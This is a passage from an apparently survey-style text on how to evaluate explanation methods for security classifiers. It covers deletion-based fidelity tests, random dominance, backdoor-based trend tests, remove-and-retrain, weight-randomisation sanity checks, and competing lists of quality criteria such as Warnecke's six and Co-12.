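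For graphs, even "remove" is ambiguous. Graph neural networks pass messages between nodes along edges. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) criticises an earlier evaluation that set the features of important nodes to zero but left their edges in place, so the nodes could still pass messages to their neighbours. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, distinguish between deleting an edge and keeping it but silencing its message. Suppose a node averages the messages 2, 4 and 9 from three neighbours, which gives 5. If the tester deletes the edges that carry 2 and 4, only 9 remains, so the average rises to 9. If the tester keeps those edges but sets their messages to zero, the network still divides by three and the average falls to 3.

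Di Mauro and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to rank edges for two kinds of removal, deleting the edges and silencing their messages, and tested each ranking with both. In nine of the 11 combinations of dataset and network they studied where the two kinds differ, each ranking did better on the test that used its own kind of removal. Occlusion benefited from a similar match between explainer and test in the XSEC comparison. Neither kind of removal solves the distribution problem, because deleting edges can create impossible molecules and silencing messages can create internal states that never occurred in training.

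### Deletion mostly turns malicious inputs into harmless ones

In *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023), Jinwen He, Kai Chen and colleagues found that deleting random features from security detectors' malicious or vulnerable inputs often lowered the score sharply and changed the verdict to "normal", but deleting features from normal inputs did not make them look malicious. In DAMD, for instance, deletion only adds no-ops, which aren't suspicious.

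Almost any explanation can therefore score well when tested on malicious files, while perhaps none will score well on harmless files. The average score for a mixed test set depends partly on how many files of each kind it contains.

A neutral replacement value would avoid this asymmetry, but one may not exist. *Back to the Baseline* (2025), a study of image classifiers, proposes that an input made entirely of the replacement value should get almost equal scores for every class. Malware detectors will probably fail this requirement because a file that does nothing is harmless.

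Researchers still use plain deletion as evidence of fidelity. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) presents a detector that flags unsafe requests to language models and quotes the passages behind each verdict. Deleting the quoted passages made the detector much less confident that the request was unsafe, and the paper cites this as support for the explanations. But deleting any part of a request may make it look safer, so the drop in confidence is hard to interpret without comparing it to the effect of random deletions of the same length.

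### When random deletion beats the explainers

He and colleagues made that comparison on a short piece of code that their detector classified as vulnerable with a score of 100%. They deleted 20% of its words, chosen in three different ways:

| Words deleted | Fall in the score | Remaining score |
|---|---|---|
| Most important according to the plain gradient | 72.33% | 27.67% |
| Most important according to Integrated Gradients | 72.39% | 27.61% |
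| Chosen at random | 88.13% | 11.87% |

Random choice did best even though it uses no information about the detector. He and colleagues call this random dominance. One piece of code is weak evidence, but they found the same problem on larger datasets. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, deleting a random 10% of each image lowered the score by 64.58 percentage points on average, while the best of ten explainers lowered it by only 53.11. On MNIST, a set of much simpler images of handwritten digits, random deletion lowered the score by about one point, and every explainer lowered it by more. The problem was milder on security data than on images but appeared for both DAMD and VulDeePecker.

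He and colleagues suspected that out-of-distribution inputs were responsible. They ran a separate tool that detects such inputs on CIFAR-10 images altered for their versions of LEMNA's three tests:

| Images | Flagged as out-of-distribution |
|---|---|
| Original images | 10.15% |
| Reduction test (important features deleted) | 64.24% |
| Augmentation test (important features added to another image) | 58.66% |
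| Synthesis test (important features on a black background) | 99.99% |

These rates confirm that the tests produce many strange inputs, but they don't fully explain random dominance. The synthesis test had the most flagged images, yet random selection ranked below all ten explainers on it.

The shape of the deleted area probably matters too. Random deletion removes small areas all over the image, whereas LIME removes whole patches and leaves the rest untouched. LIME had the smallest fall of any explainer on the reduction test, at 27.15 points, but the second-best result on the synthesis test, where intact patches are an advantage.

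### Random choice can win without a broken input

The toy detector shows that random dominance doesn't require strange inputs at all. Its rule covers all 32 combinations of the five features, so it has no out-of-distribution inputs. If the tester deletes two features from the toy app, there are ten possible pairs. Four of them ({1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}) break both reasons for the verdict and lower the score by 0.90. The other six change nothing, so a random pair lowers the score on average by:

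4 × 0.90 / 10 = 0.36

Deleting {1, 2}, a correct reason for the verdict, lowers the score by 0. Random choice wins because the detector has a spare reason.

The result reverses when the tester keeps features instead of deleting them. Keeping only {1, 2} preserves the full score, whereas keeping only a random pair lowers it by 0.72 on average. The CIFAR-10 results have the same pattern, with random selection winning when the tester deletes features and losing when the tester keeps them. Spare reasons may be part of the cause there too, since a photograph usually contains more than one clue to its subject.

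Very confident detectors cause a related problem. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) studied detectors of faked images whose scores were often close to 1, so deletion curves had little room to show differences. An initial deletion-curve analysis ranked the detectors in the opposite order to every other measure. The study switched to removing one of 64 patches at a time and checking whether patches with higher attributions had larger effects. This makes the level of the score irrelevant, but it would fail for the toy app, where removing any single feature has no effect.

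### Trend tests

He et al. proposed three tests that don't delete features. Each test gradually changes a model or an input in a way that has a known effect, then checks whether the explanations change to match. Two of the tests use a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker, or in this case the tester, plants in a model by adding training examples with a distinctive trigger and a false label.

- In the evolving-model-with-backdoor test, the tester trains a backdoor into a clean model and saves copies along the way. As the backdoor takes hold, the explanations should include more of the trigger.
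- In the partial-trigger test, the model already has the backdoor. The tester adds 10% of the trigger to an input, then 20%, and so on up to 100%. The explanations should again include more and more of it.
- In the evolving-model test, there is no backdoor. The tester saves copies of a model during ordinary training and measures how much its loss (its error on the training task) changes between copies. When the loss settles down, the explanations should settle down too.

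The result of each test is a correlation between the two trends. For the backdoor tests it is:

ρ = corr(P, S), where S = (trigger features among the top features) / (all trigger features)

Here P is the probability of the backdoor's false label. P and S are measured at every step, and a correlation near 1 is good.

For PDF malware, the trigger was a combination of four features that never occurred in the original data. For Android malware, it was 20 no-ops at the end of the file, and for vulnerable code it was a loop that never runs. The backdoors worked on at least 98.5% of inputs with the trigger, and the detectors stayed accurate on normal inputs.

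The best explainer varied between detectors. On PDF malware, the plain gradient had the highest average correlation, at 0.66, followed at 0.63 by Integrated SmoothGrad-Squared, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over noisy copies of the input. Integrated Gradients itself did poorly, although it had the best descriptive accuracy when Warnecke and colleagues tested a similar PDF detector. On vulnerable code, Integrated Gradients came first with 0.45 and Integrated SmoothGrad-Squared second with 0.30. On Android malware, explainers that use gradients generally did better than those that use only the detector's outputs.

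There is some evidence that the trend tests measure something useful. On MNIST, where random dominance wasn't a problem, they favoured the same three explainers as the deletion tests. He and colleagues also trained a classifier on images of aeroplanes in front of coasts and cats in bedrooms. It was 90.10% accurate on the backgrounds alone but 58.45% on the objects alone, so it relied on the backgrounds. For this model, the trend tests rated Integrated SmoothGrad-Squared above Integrated Gradients, and the former's explanations matched the backgrounds much better. However, this check covered only one model and two explainers.

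The tests also have serious weaknesses. The backdoor tests apply explainers to a modified detector, and an explainer that finds a planted trigger may still miss the subtler patterns the original detector uses. The evolving-model test checks only whether explanations stabilize at the right time, so an explainer that settles on the wrong features could still score well.

The security results are also rather limited. The best explainer for vulnerable code reached a correlation of 0.45, which is small on He and colleagues' own scale. The tests that follow a model through training used only five or six saved copies of each security detector. He and colleagues also replaced copies that departed strongly from the expected trend. They describe this as a rare correction for unstable training, but it means the trend is partly a result of selection.

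The Android trigger is made of no-ops, so an explainer that tests importance by replacing instructions with no-ops cannot detect it, because the replacement changes nothing. If LIME and SHAP worked this way in the experiment, their poor results on Android malware may be due more to the trigger than to the explainers.

### Retraining after removal

Another solution is to train a new model after deleting features, so that it is tested on the same kind of input it was trained on. Hooker and colleagues proposed this in 2019 as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". As Sarpong and Commey describe it, the tester deletes the explainer's highest-ranked features from the whole dataset, trains a new model on what is left, and measures its accuracy. If the explainer found the important features, accuracy should fall further than after random deletion.

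Hooker and colleagues found that many popular explainers did no better than random. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) reproduced this result on three image datasets in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*. With 90% of features deleted, all three explainers they tested did worse than random. Cai and colleagues argue that ROAR is mainly at fault.

Their main reason is that removing the highest attributions leaves features with negative attributions in place. Suppose a feature appears in 40 harmless apps and 10 malicious ones. It is evidence that an app is harmless, so it may get a high attribution in the harmless apps and a negative one in the malicious apps. ROAR then deletes it from the 40 harmless apps but leaves it in the 10 malicious ones. The share of apps with this feature that are malicious rises from 20% to 100%, so the new model can use the feature to recognise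 malware. This effect makes a good explainer look bad, and Cai and colleagues prove a general version of it.

Redundant features also cause problems. If many malicious apps resemble the toy app, a model trained without features 1 and 2 can learn to use 3 and 4 instead. Its accuracy hardly falls, even though the original detector may have depended on both pairs.

Cai and colleagues suggest keeping the highest-ranked features and deleting the rest. If the explanation is good, the new model should still have high accuracy. With this change, Integrated Gradients came first on all three datasets, as they had expected from the theory behind it. But judging a test by whether the expected explainer wins is somewhat circular. Integrated Gradients also had an advantage because its baseline was the value that replaced deleted features. On SwinT, a larger image model, Integrated Gradients did no better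 than random. Cai and colleagues suggest that the effects of interacting features may cancel out along the straight path the method follows.

Retraining also takes a lot of computing time. Testing six explainers at nine levels of deletion, with five repeats, would require 270 training runs for a single detector. Cai and colleagues instead adjust only the final layer of the existing model on a tenth of the data, which they estimate is 100 times faster than full retraining.

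A more basic limitation is that ROAR doesn't test an explanation of the original detector's verdict. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, points out that retraining measures how informative an explainer's chosen features are on average, not whether any single explanation is right. An analyst would learn little from ROAR about why a detector flagged a particular file.

### Smaller holes and models trained to handle them

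Zheng and colleagues' solution for graphs, robust fidelity, leaves the model unchanged and deletes less of the input at a time. In their experiments, the tester deletes a random 10% of the explanation's edges instead of all of them, repeats this many times, and averages the fall in the score. To test the measure, they took explanations known to be correct and damaged them by different amounts, so they knew how the explanations should rank. A perfect measure would have a correlation of −1 with the amount of damage.

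On the molecule dataset, with one type of network, ordinary fidelity+ had a correlation of −0.19 and the robust version had −1.00. The robust version failed completely in one of the eight cases, where both versions had a correlation of +1.00 and so ranked the explanations in reverse order. Zheng and colleagues think the network in that case may have generalised poorly to the task.

Deleting fewer features at a time also makes redundant reasons harder to detect. A tester who deleted one feature at a time from the toy app would find every explanation equally bad. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge the extreme case of this trade-off, in which deleting nothing avoids strange inputs entirely but provides no information.

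The same group later combined smaller deletions with extra training in *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024). The tester trains a copy of the model further on inputs with random parts missing, then deletes random parts of the explanation, but never more of the input than was missing in this training. The same copy works for every explainer, so the method takes much less compute than ROAR. The parts removed in training also don't depend on any explanation, which matters because in ROAR the shape of the deleted area can itself reveal an image's class.

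To compare the measures, they took explanations from Grad-CAM, an explainer for image models, and added increasing amounts of noise. The correlations with the true ranking were as follows (−1 is perfect and +1 is a complete reversal):

| Measure | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fidelity | 0.81 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Robust fidelity | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −0.60 | −1.00 |

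F-Fidelity did best overall, though it was far from perfect on CIFAR-100. On short film reviews, ordinary deletion ranked the explanations almost perfectly, so the size of the problem depends on the data. The experiments did not include security detectors, and they show only that a measure can detect added noise, which is probably easier than choosing between two reasonable explainers.

The copy is still a different model from the one that gave the verdict. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids this problem by training the deployed model itself to handle blanked-out words. This did not reduce performance on any of 16 text datasets, and a statistical test confirmed that inputs with blanks were no longer out-of-distribution. A detector that reads source code as tokens could probably use the same approach, but its developers would have to plan for it before deployment,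 so it would not help with detectors already in use.

### Realistic replacements

A tester can fill the gaps left by deleted features with realistic content, instead of training a model to accept inputs with gaps. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) generates a new version of the input without the content in question. As a control, it also deletes the same amount of content at random.

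A realistic replacement may restore the information the tester wanted to remove. *Back to the Baseline* gives the example of a classifier that recognises wolves by the snow behind them. If the tester deletes the snow, a generative model will probably fill the gap with more snow. The classifier's score then stays the same, so a correct explanation looks wrong.

Programs have the same problem. If an app contains code that sends SMS messages, the most realistic replacement for a deleted SMS permission would simply restore it. Removing the code as well would produce a consistent app, but the test would no longer measure the effect of the permission alone.

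### Randomising the model instead of the input

Weight-randomisation checks test explanations without deleting features. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that an explanation should depend on what the model has learned, which its weights encode. They replaced the weights with random numbers, all at once or layer by layer, and compared the new explanations with the old ones. If an explanation barely changes, it can't reveal much about the trained model. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the explainers passed both this check and a similar one using models trained on random labels.

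The check can still expose weak explainers. When *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image model, the explanations from SplitLRP, one of its own methods, stayed almost identical, with similarities of about 0.99 and 1.00.

However, the result can depend heavily on how the tester measures similarity. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), an image model that produces its own explanations, the explanations before and after randomisation had a near-perfect cosine similarity of 0.963, but the most important tenth of the image overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would produce. Cosine similarity was high because both explanations were smooth and had no negative values. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), Binder and colleagues reported a related problem, that similarity can stay misleadingly high because some of the input's structure survives the randomisation.

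Whether an explainer passes a sanity check can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) designed images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. The explainer guided backpropagation passed the check on these images, and the study concluded that the check gave no reason to prefer the plain gradient over guided backpropagation.

The check can rule out an explainer that ignores the detector, but it can't confirm that an explanation of a particular verdict is correct. An explainer that turned the weights into meaningless numbers would pass, because different weights would give different numbers.

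## What does fidelity leave out, and is any list of criteria complete?

A perfectly faithful explanation can still be useless to an analyst, for example if it lists thousands of features or takes an hour to compute. Warnecke and colleagues therefore proposed six criteria for choosing an explainer. Descriptive accuracy (their measure of fidelity) and sparsity apply in any field. They added explainer completeness, stability, efficiency and robustness for security, where an analyst needs a reliable explanation for every input and an attacker may try to prevent one.

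They compared six explainers on four detectors: Drebin+, Mimicus+, DAMD and VulDeePecker. The exact numbers are mainly of historical interest, because the results are several years old and the detectors were small networks of four to six layers. But the results clearly show how much a ranking of explainers depends on the criterion.

### Sparsity

An analyst needs descriptive accuracy because an inaccurate explanation directs attention to the wrong part of a program. But an accurate explanation can still be too long to read. People can't check thousands of instructions one by one, or take them in all at once as they would a photograph.

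Sparsity measures how far an explanation concentrates on a few features. Warnecke and colleagues scale the attributions to lie between −1 and 1 and calculate the "mass around zero":

MAZ(r) = share of features whose scaled attribution lies between −r and r

They plot this share for every r from 0 to 1 and take the area under the curve, which is larger for sparser explanations. For one malicious Android app, LRP gave 14 features a scaled attribution above 0.2, whereas LEMNA gave 2,048.

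A sparse explanation can still pick the wrong features. The Shapley values for the toy app are 0.225 for features 1 to 4 and 0 for the launcher icon, so only one feature in five has a value of zero and the area is 0.2. An explanation that credits only the launcher icon has an area of 0.8, although the icon has no effect on the verdict. Warnecke and colleagues therefore require an explainer to do well on both accuracy and sparsity.

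### Explainer completeness

Explainer completeness, the ability to return a usable explanation for every input, is a problem for LIME, SHAP and LEMNA because they need some of their altered copies of the input to get the opposite verdict. Warnecke and colleagues found that 5% of the copies can be enough in some cases. They then counted how many inputs reached that level:

| Detector | Harmless inputs that reached 5% | Malicious or vulnerable inputs that reached 5% |
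|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 24.2% | 97.1% |
| Mimicus+ | 73.5% | 98.9% |
| DAMD | 5.9% | 94.8% |
| VulDeePecker | 90.5% | 99.8% |

Most harmless Drebin+ apps did not produce enough copies with the opposite verdict, because of the same asymmetry that distorts deletion tests. The paper puts the share that did at 31% in the main text, but at both 24.2% and 32.6% in the appendix. The shortfall is serious for an analyst investigating a missed attack, who needs to know why the detector classified a malicious file as harmless.

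Warnecke and colleagues treat explainers that use the network's internals as complete by definition, since they calculate attributions directly from its weights. This seems too generous, because the plain gradient is zero wherever the score has levelled off, and Integrated Gradients returns only zeros when the input equals the baseline. A list of zeros calculated from the network's weights is no more useful to an analyst than one from SHAP.

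### Stability

An explainer is stable if it gives the same explanation each time someone runs it on the same input. An analyst can't rely on a list of suspicious features that changes with every run. Warnecke and colleagues ran each explainer three times and measured the average overlap between the top ten features, or the top 50 for DAMD:

| Detector | LIME | LEMNA | SHAP | Gradients, Integrated Gradients and LRP |
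|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 48.0% | 42.1% | 25.7% | 100% |
| Mimicus+ | 44.6% | 30.4% | 41.1% | 100% |
| DAMD | 4.0% | 1.6% | 0.7% | 100% |
| VulDeePecker | 44.6% | 41.6% | 44.0% | 100% |

Repeated runs of LIME, LEMNA and SHAP therefore shared less than half of their top features on every detector, and at most 4% on DAMD. The DAMD result isn't very surprising, because LIME and LEMNA used only 500 altered copies per input, far too few to estimate the importance of hundreds of thousands of instructions. More copies would probably make the explanations more stable, but also slower to compute.

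LIME would get a perfect stability score if it used the same random numbers every time, but its explanations would be no more accurate. The score can also penalise correct explanations. An explainer that returned {1, 2} for the toy app on one run and {3, 4} on the next would have an overlap of zero, even though each pair is enough for the verdict.

### Efficiency and robustness

Warnecke and colleagues call an explainer efficient if it doesn't delay an expert's normal work. They set no time limit because the work varies, but they give LEMNA as a clear example of failure, since it needed about an hour to explain the largest app in the DAMD data. On average, LEMNA took about 690 seconds per app, compared with 0.011 seconds for the plain gradient. At those rates, explaining 1,000 apps would take about eight days with LEMNA and 11 seconds with the plain gradient.

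An explainer is robust if an attacker can't stop its explanations from matching the detector's verdicts. This matters in security because someone who wants to fool a detector may also want to mislead the analyst who checks it. Earlier research had shown that people can cause such mismatches by manipulating inputs or models.

Warnecke and colleagues relied on that research instead of measuring robustness themselves, and they rated all six explainers as weak. They pointed out that the known attacks need access to parts of the system and would need further work before they applied to programs. The rating is a reasonable warning, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the six explainers because it is the same for all of them.

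### The ranking depends on the criterion

Averaged over the four detectors, the measured results were as follows:

| Explainer | Score left after deletion (low is good) | Sparsity (high is good) | Stability (high is good) | Seconds per input (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.30 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.013 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.21 |
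| Gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |

(The summary in the paper gives 0.05 seconds for LRP, but its times for the four detectors average 0.013.)

The plain gradient is the fastest method and Integrated Gradients is the most accurate, but each ranks only fourth on the other measure. LEMNA is more accurate than SHAP, but it is slower and its explanations are less sparse.

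Warnecke and colleagues' averages don't quite support their conclusion that explainers with access to the network's internals did better on every criterion. LIME, which lacks that access, was slightly more accurate than the plain gradient and faster than Integrated Gradients, although its time excludes creating and classifying the altered copies. Their recommendation of Integrated Gradients and LRP is better supported, since both did well on accuracy, sparsity and stability.

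That recommendation doesn't help someone who can't see inside the detector, such as an auditor testing a commercial product. Warnecke and colleagues suggest that such a person use LIME, or train a copy of the detector and explain the copy. When they explained copies with LRP, the top ten features overlapped with those for the original by about 70% on Drebin+ and 55% on Mimicus+. The six criteria don't include access, even though an explainer that needs more access than the user has can't be used, whatever its scores.

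### Later studies with several criteria

In their study of intrusion alerts, Kalakoti and colleagues measured more than the faithfulness correlation and monotonicity discussed earlier. They also measured the following:

- Sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation when the input changes slightly but the verdict stays the same.
- Complexity is the entropy of the attributions, which is high when the explanation spreads importance over many features.
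- Agreement with analysts is the share of five features, chosen by analysts at the operations centre, that the explainer also ranks highly.

| Explainer | Sensitivity (low is good) | Complexity (low is good) | Agreement with analysts (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.362 | 3.03 | 0.525 |
| SHAP | 0.025 | 2.47 | 0.474 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.177 | 2.17 | 0.341 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.0008 | 2.26 | 0.675 |

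Integrated Gradients gave the simplest explanations but had the lowest faithfulness correlation and the lowest agreement with analysts. LIME did worst on sensitivity and complexity but came second in agreement with analysts. If the entropy uses natural logarithms, as is usual, LIME's explanations were about as complex as ones that spread importance equally over 21 features, compared with nine for Integrated Gradients.

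DeepLIFT came first on every measure except complexity, where it was a close second. But its large lead on sensitivity may be partly due to the scale of its attributions. As Kalakoti and colleagues define sensitivity, dividing every attribution by 100 would also divide the sensitivity by 100 without making the explanation any steadier.

The ranking of explainers doesn't always change with the measure. *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection* (Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) tested five explainers on a detector that reads programs as graphs. Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient did best both on fidelity and on the detector's accuracy when it saw only the explanation. That accuracy was lowest with GNNExplainer.

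The way Shokouhinejad and colleagues turned edge scores into an explanation also had a large effect. The usual method takes the highest-scoring edges, which can leave a graph in disconnected pieces. They instead started from the highest-scoring edge and repeatedly added the next highest-scoring edge connected to those already chosen. For GNNExplainer, this nearly doubled the detector's accuracy on explanations that kept less than 90% of the edges. Differences between explainers can therefore come partly from how their scores are turned into explanations.

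They also measured consistency by making 20 slightly altered versions of each graph, discarding those that changed the verdict, and recording the gap between the highest and lowest fidelity scores. This measures how much fidelity varies, but the explanation can change while fidelity stays the same. If an explainer returned {1, 2} for one version of the toy app and {3, 4} for another, its fidelity would be identical and its consistency perfect, although the two explanations have nothing in common.

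Fan, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Trust Your Explanations?*, had earlier designed measures of stability, robustness and effectiveness for explanations of Android malware detection, and applied them to five explainers and five malware collections. Their motivating example was an app that a classifier had flagged. LIME counted the app's permission to read SMS messages as evidence of malware, while SHAP counted it as evidence against. Anchor and LORE, which produce rules instead of attributions, gave rules with no feature in common.

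Both explainers may be right despite this disagreement. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data*, point out that LIME estimates how important a feature is near the input, while SHAP estimates how far the feature moves the prediction from the average, and that evaluations usually ignore this difference. Mass around zero also can't measure how sparse a rule is, because it needs numerical attributions.

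A wider security study also found that different criteria favour different explainers. Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics for Interpretability, Trustworthiness, and Usability*, tested nine explainers on system logs, malware and images altered to fool a model. Integrated Gradients was better than LIME and SHAP at finding the features relevant to a prediction. But its attributions did not differ significantly between normal and altered samples, whereas those of the plain gradient did. Bhusal and colleagues require usability as well as stability, fidelity and robustness, so usability is an obvious candidate for addition to the six criteria.

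### Six, twelve or twenty criteria

The best-known general list comes from Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. They call it Co-12 because it has twelve properties whose names all begin with "Co". Half of the six security criteria have a rough counterpart in it:

| Co-12 property | What it asks about the explanation | Closest of the six criteria |
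|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Is it faithful to the model? | Descriptive accuracy |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour does it cover? | None |
| Consistency | Do identical inputs get identical explanations? | Stability |
| Continuity | Do similar inputs get similar explanations? | None |
| Contrastivity | Does it explain why the model gave this output and not another? | None |
| Covariate complexity | Do its features mean something to a person? | None |
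| Compactness | How long is it? | Sparsity |
| Composition | Is its format clear? | None |
| Confidence | Does it include accurate information about certainty? | None |
| Context | Does it suit the user's needs? | None |
| Coherence | Does it fit what people already know? | None |
| Controllability | Can the user interact with it? | None |

Explainer completeness, efficiency and robustness against attackers have no direct counterpart in Co-12. Nauta and colleagues excluded run time because it doesn't directly affect the quality of an explanation. That makes sense for judging an explanation someone already has, but an analyst with a queue of alarms may never see an explanation that takes an hour to produce.

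Some of the properties missing from the six criteria matter in security too. Warnecke and colleagues themselves found that an analyst would have difficulty using the tokens highlighted in explanations for VulDeePecker. Analysts read source code, but the detector works with tokens that replace names and numbers with generic labels, and it cuts off long snippets. An explanation could do well on all six criteria and still have this problem, which belongs under covariate complexity in Co-12.

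Velmurugan and colleagues arrived at 20 criteria, in six groups, by reviewing 65 studies:

- fidelity to the model;
- invariance, meaning how explanations vary across data and models;
- fidelity to the real world or the training data;
- complexity, both of the explanation and of computing it;
- safety, meaning whether people can use the explanation without a risk of harm;
- usefulness for a particular application.

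This list includes the amount of computation an explainer needs, which Co-12 leaves out. But it covers only tests without human participants, so it isn't a longer version of Co-12.

Counting criteria isn't very informative, because authors name them inconsistently. Velmurugan and colleagues found that researchers had called one kind of fidelity "correctness", "soundness", "truthfulness" and "monotonicity", among other names. Warnecke and colleagues use "robustness" to mean resistance to an attacker, while Kalakoti and colleagues use it to mean steadiness under small changes. The same test can also count towards different criteria. *EXCODER* (2026), a study of time-series classifiers, uses deletion checks to measure Co-12 completeness, whereas security researchers use them as the standard test of fidelity.

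### Where the lists come from

None of these lists comes from a systematic analysis of what a particular user has to do. Warnecke and colleagues come closest, since they give a practical reason for each of their six criteria. Those reasons justify including the six, but they don't show that no others are needed.

Nauta and colleagues collected their properties from conceptual papers about good explanations and merged those that overlapped. They tried to cover as many of the published properties as possible, so the list is a good summary of what researchers had thought of, but it would miss a need that nobody had written about.

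The review by Velmurugan and colleagues excluded papers that proposed criteria without a way to measure them. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) reviewed 15 surveys and dropped criteria for the same reason, leaving eleven. Requiring a measure is sensible for a practical guide, but it leaves out important needs that are hard to quantify.

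Löfström and colleagues also found no threshold for an acceptable result on any criterion. Without thresholds, a comparison can show that one explainer is better than another, but not that either is good enough to use. This would remain a problem even if the list of criteria were complete.

### Criteria that conflict

Adding criteria doesn't necessarily make an evaluation better, because some criteria conflict. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge one such conflict, between covering all of a model's behaviour and keeping the explanation short. For the toy app, {1, 2, 3, 4} covers both reasons for the verdict but is twice as long as {1, 2}, which omits the second reason.

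Continuity can conflict with fidelity. Suppose the toy app stops contacting the listed address, so feature 4 disappears. Its score stays at 0.95 because features 1 and 2 are still present. The Shapley values change a lot, however:

| Feature | Shapley value with feature 4 | Shapley value without feature 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sends SMS messages | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| 2. Reads the phone's identity | 0.225 | 0.45 |
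| 3. Loads code at run time | 0.225 | 0 |
| 4. Contacts a listed address | 0.225 | 0 |
| 5. Has a launcher icon | 0 | 0 |

The two apps differ in one feature and get the same score, so by a continuity test their explanations should be similar. But there were two reasons for the score before the change and only one after it, so an explanation that stayed the same would be less faithful.

A similar conflict arises when researchers compare explanations across different models. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, argue that fidelity isn't enough, since an explanation can be perfectly faithful to a model that guesses at random. They train several image classifiers, leaving out a different part of the data each time, and compare explanations of the same image from a model that saw it in training and one that did not. When both models are right, the explanations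 should be similar:

MeGe = 1 / (1 + average distance between the two explanations)

MeGe (mean generalizability) is close to 1 when the explanations barely change. Fel and colleagues add relative consistency, which is high when explanations differ more where one model is right and the other is wrong.

These measures make sense as a test of the model and the explainer together. Fel and colleagues used them this way to show that networks whose output can't change faster than their input gave better explanations, with similar accuracy. The measures can be misleading as a test of the explainer alone. Two Android detectors trained on slightly different data might both flag the toy app, one relying on features 1 and 2 and the other on features 3 and 4. A faithful explainer would then have to give a different explanation for each detector.

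Fidelity also conflicts with coherence whenever a detector relies on an artefact, because the faithful explanation looks wrong to an expert. An average over all the criteria would hide these conflicts. Someone has to decide which criterion takes priority, because the lists don't rank them.

### How to test a claim of completeness

A set of criteria is complete for a particular purpose if nothing else about an explanation affects how useful it is for that purpose. A single pair of explanations can show that a set is incomplete, if they get the same result on every criterion but are not equally useful for that purpose.

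The rationales {1, 2} and {3, 4} for the toy app are such a pair. Each has two features and is enough for the verdict, and deleting either one leaves the score at 0.95. If one explainer always returned {1, 2} and another always returned {3, 4}, with the same speed, stability, explainer completeness and robustness, the two explainers would score equally on all six criteria. But an analyst who has to contain an infection would much rather have {3, 4}, because it points to a malicious address to block and to look for in traffic from other devices. The six criteria are therefore incomplete for this task.

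Co-12 can distinguish between the two explanations because it includes context, meaning how well an explanation suits the user's needs. But suiting the user's needs is nearly the same as being useful. Adding "useful for the task" would make any list complete, but the tester still wouldn't know what to measure. A more specific list is more likely to leave something out.

### Would starting from analysts' tasks settle it?

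Lukas and Garcia (2024), in *Bridging the Explanation Gap in AI Security*, start from four kinds of people who use explanations: an end user who wants to understand one verdict, a developer who wants to improve the detector, an evaluator who wants to understand its general behaviour, and an attacker who wants to copy it. They write that how to link these people's needs to evaluation criteria "remains unsolved". They therefore give each person a task and measure how well an explainer helps with it, instead of making a list of criteria.

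They tested LIME, SHAP, Anchor and RISE (which estimates importance by randomly hiding parts of the input) on four kinds of detector for malicious network traffic. No explainer was best at every task. For the developer's task, they removed the features that the explainer ranked lowest, retrained the detector and measured the change in its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. With SHAP, the score rose by 17.5% for a neural network but fell by 21.0% for a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. Removing randomly chosen features lowered the support vector machine's score by only 5.2%.

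The advantage of this approach is that it measures the result people care about and doesn't need a complete list of criteria to predict it. But it works only if the measurement matches the task. Lukas and Garcia measure "understanding" by changing features in order of importance and counting the steps until the verdict changes. This is essentially a deletion test, which an explainer can pass without anyone understanding its explanations.

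The test also shares the usual weakness of deletion tests, that the result depends on the value used to replace features. For a random forest, which combines many decision trees, LIME was best with an unusual replacement value, needing 1.5 steps on average compared with 7.5 for RISE. With the median value, RISE was best with about 1.0 steps and LIME needed 1.3.

An evaluation that starts from a list of tasks may also be incomplete. Kalakoti and colleagues mention two uses that don't fit neatly into the four tasks: reconstructing how an attack happened and showing that an organisation has complied with regulations. A tester also can't simply add up the results for all tasks, because an explanation that helps an attacker copy a detector scores well on the attacker's task, but the detector's owner would consider this a flaw.

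For some tasks, however, a list of criteria can be proved complete. The developer uses the explanations only to decide which features to remove before retraining. If two explainers lead to the same choice, no other difference between their explanations can affect the retrained detector. This proof is possible because the procedure specifies exactly how the developer uses an explanation. An analyst who reads an explanation and decides what to do next follows no such procedure, so a list of criteria for that use can still be incomplete even after many failed attempts to find a counterexample.

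## Why is fidelity often the only criterion measured?

Researchers who explain security detectors often report a fidelity score and little else, but some measure several qualities and others don't test fidelity at all.

### What recent papers measure

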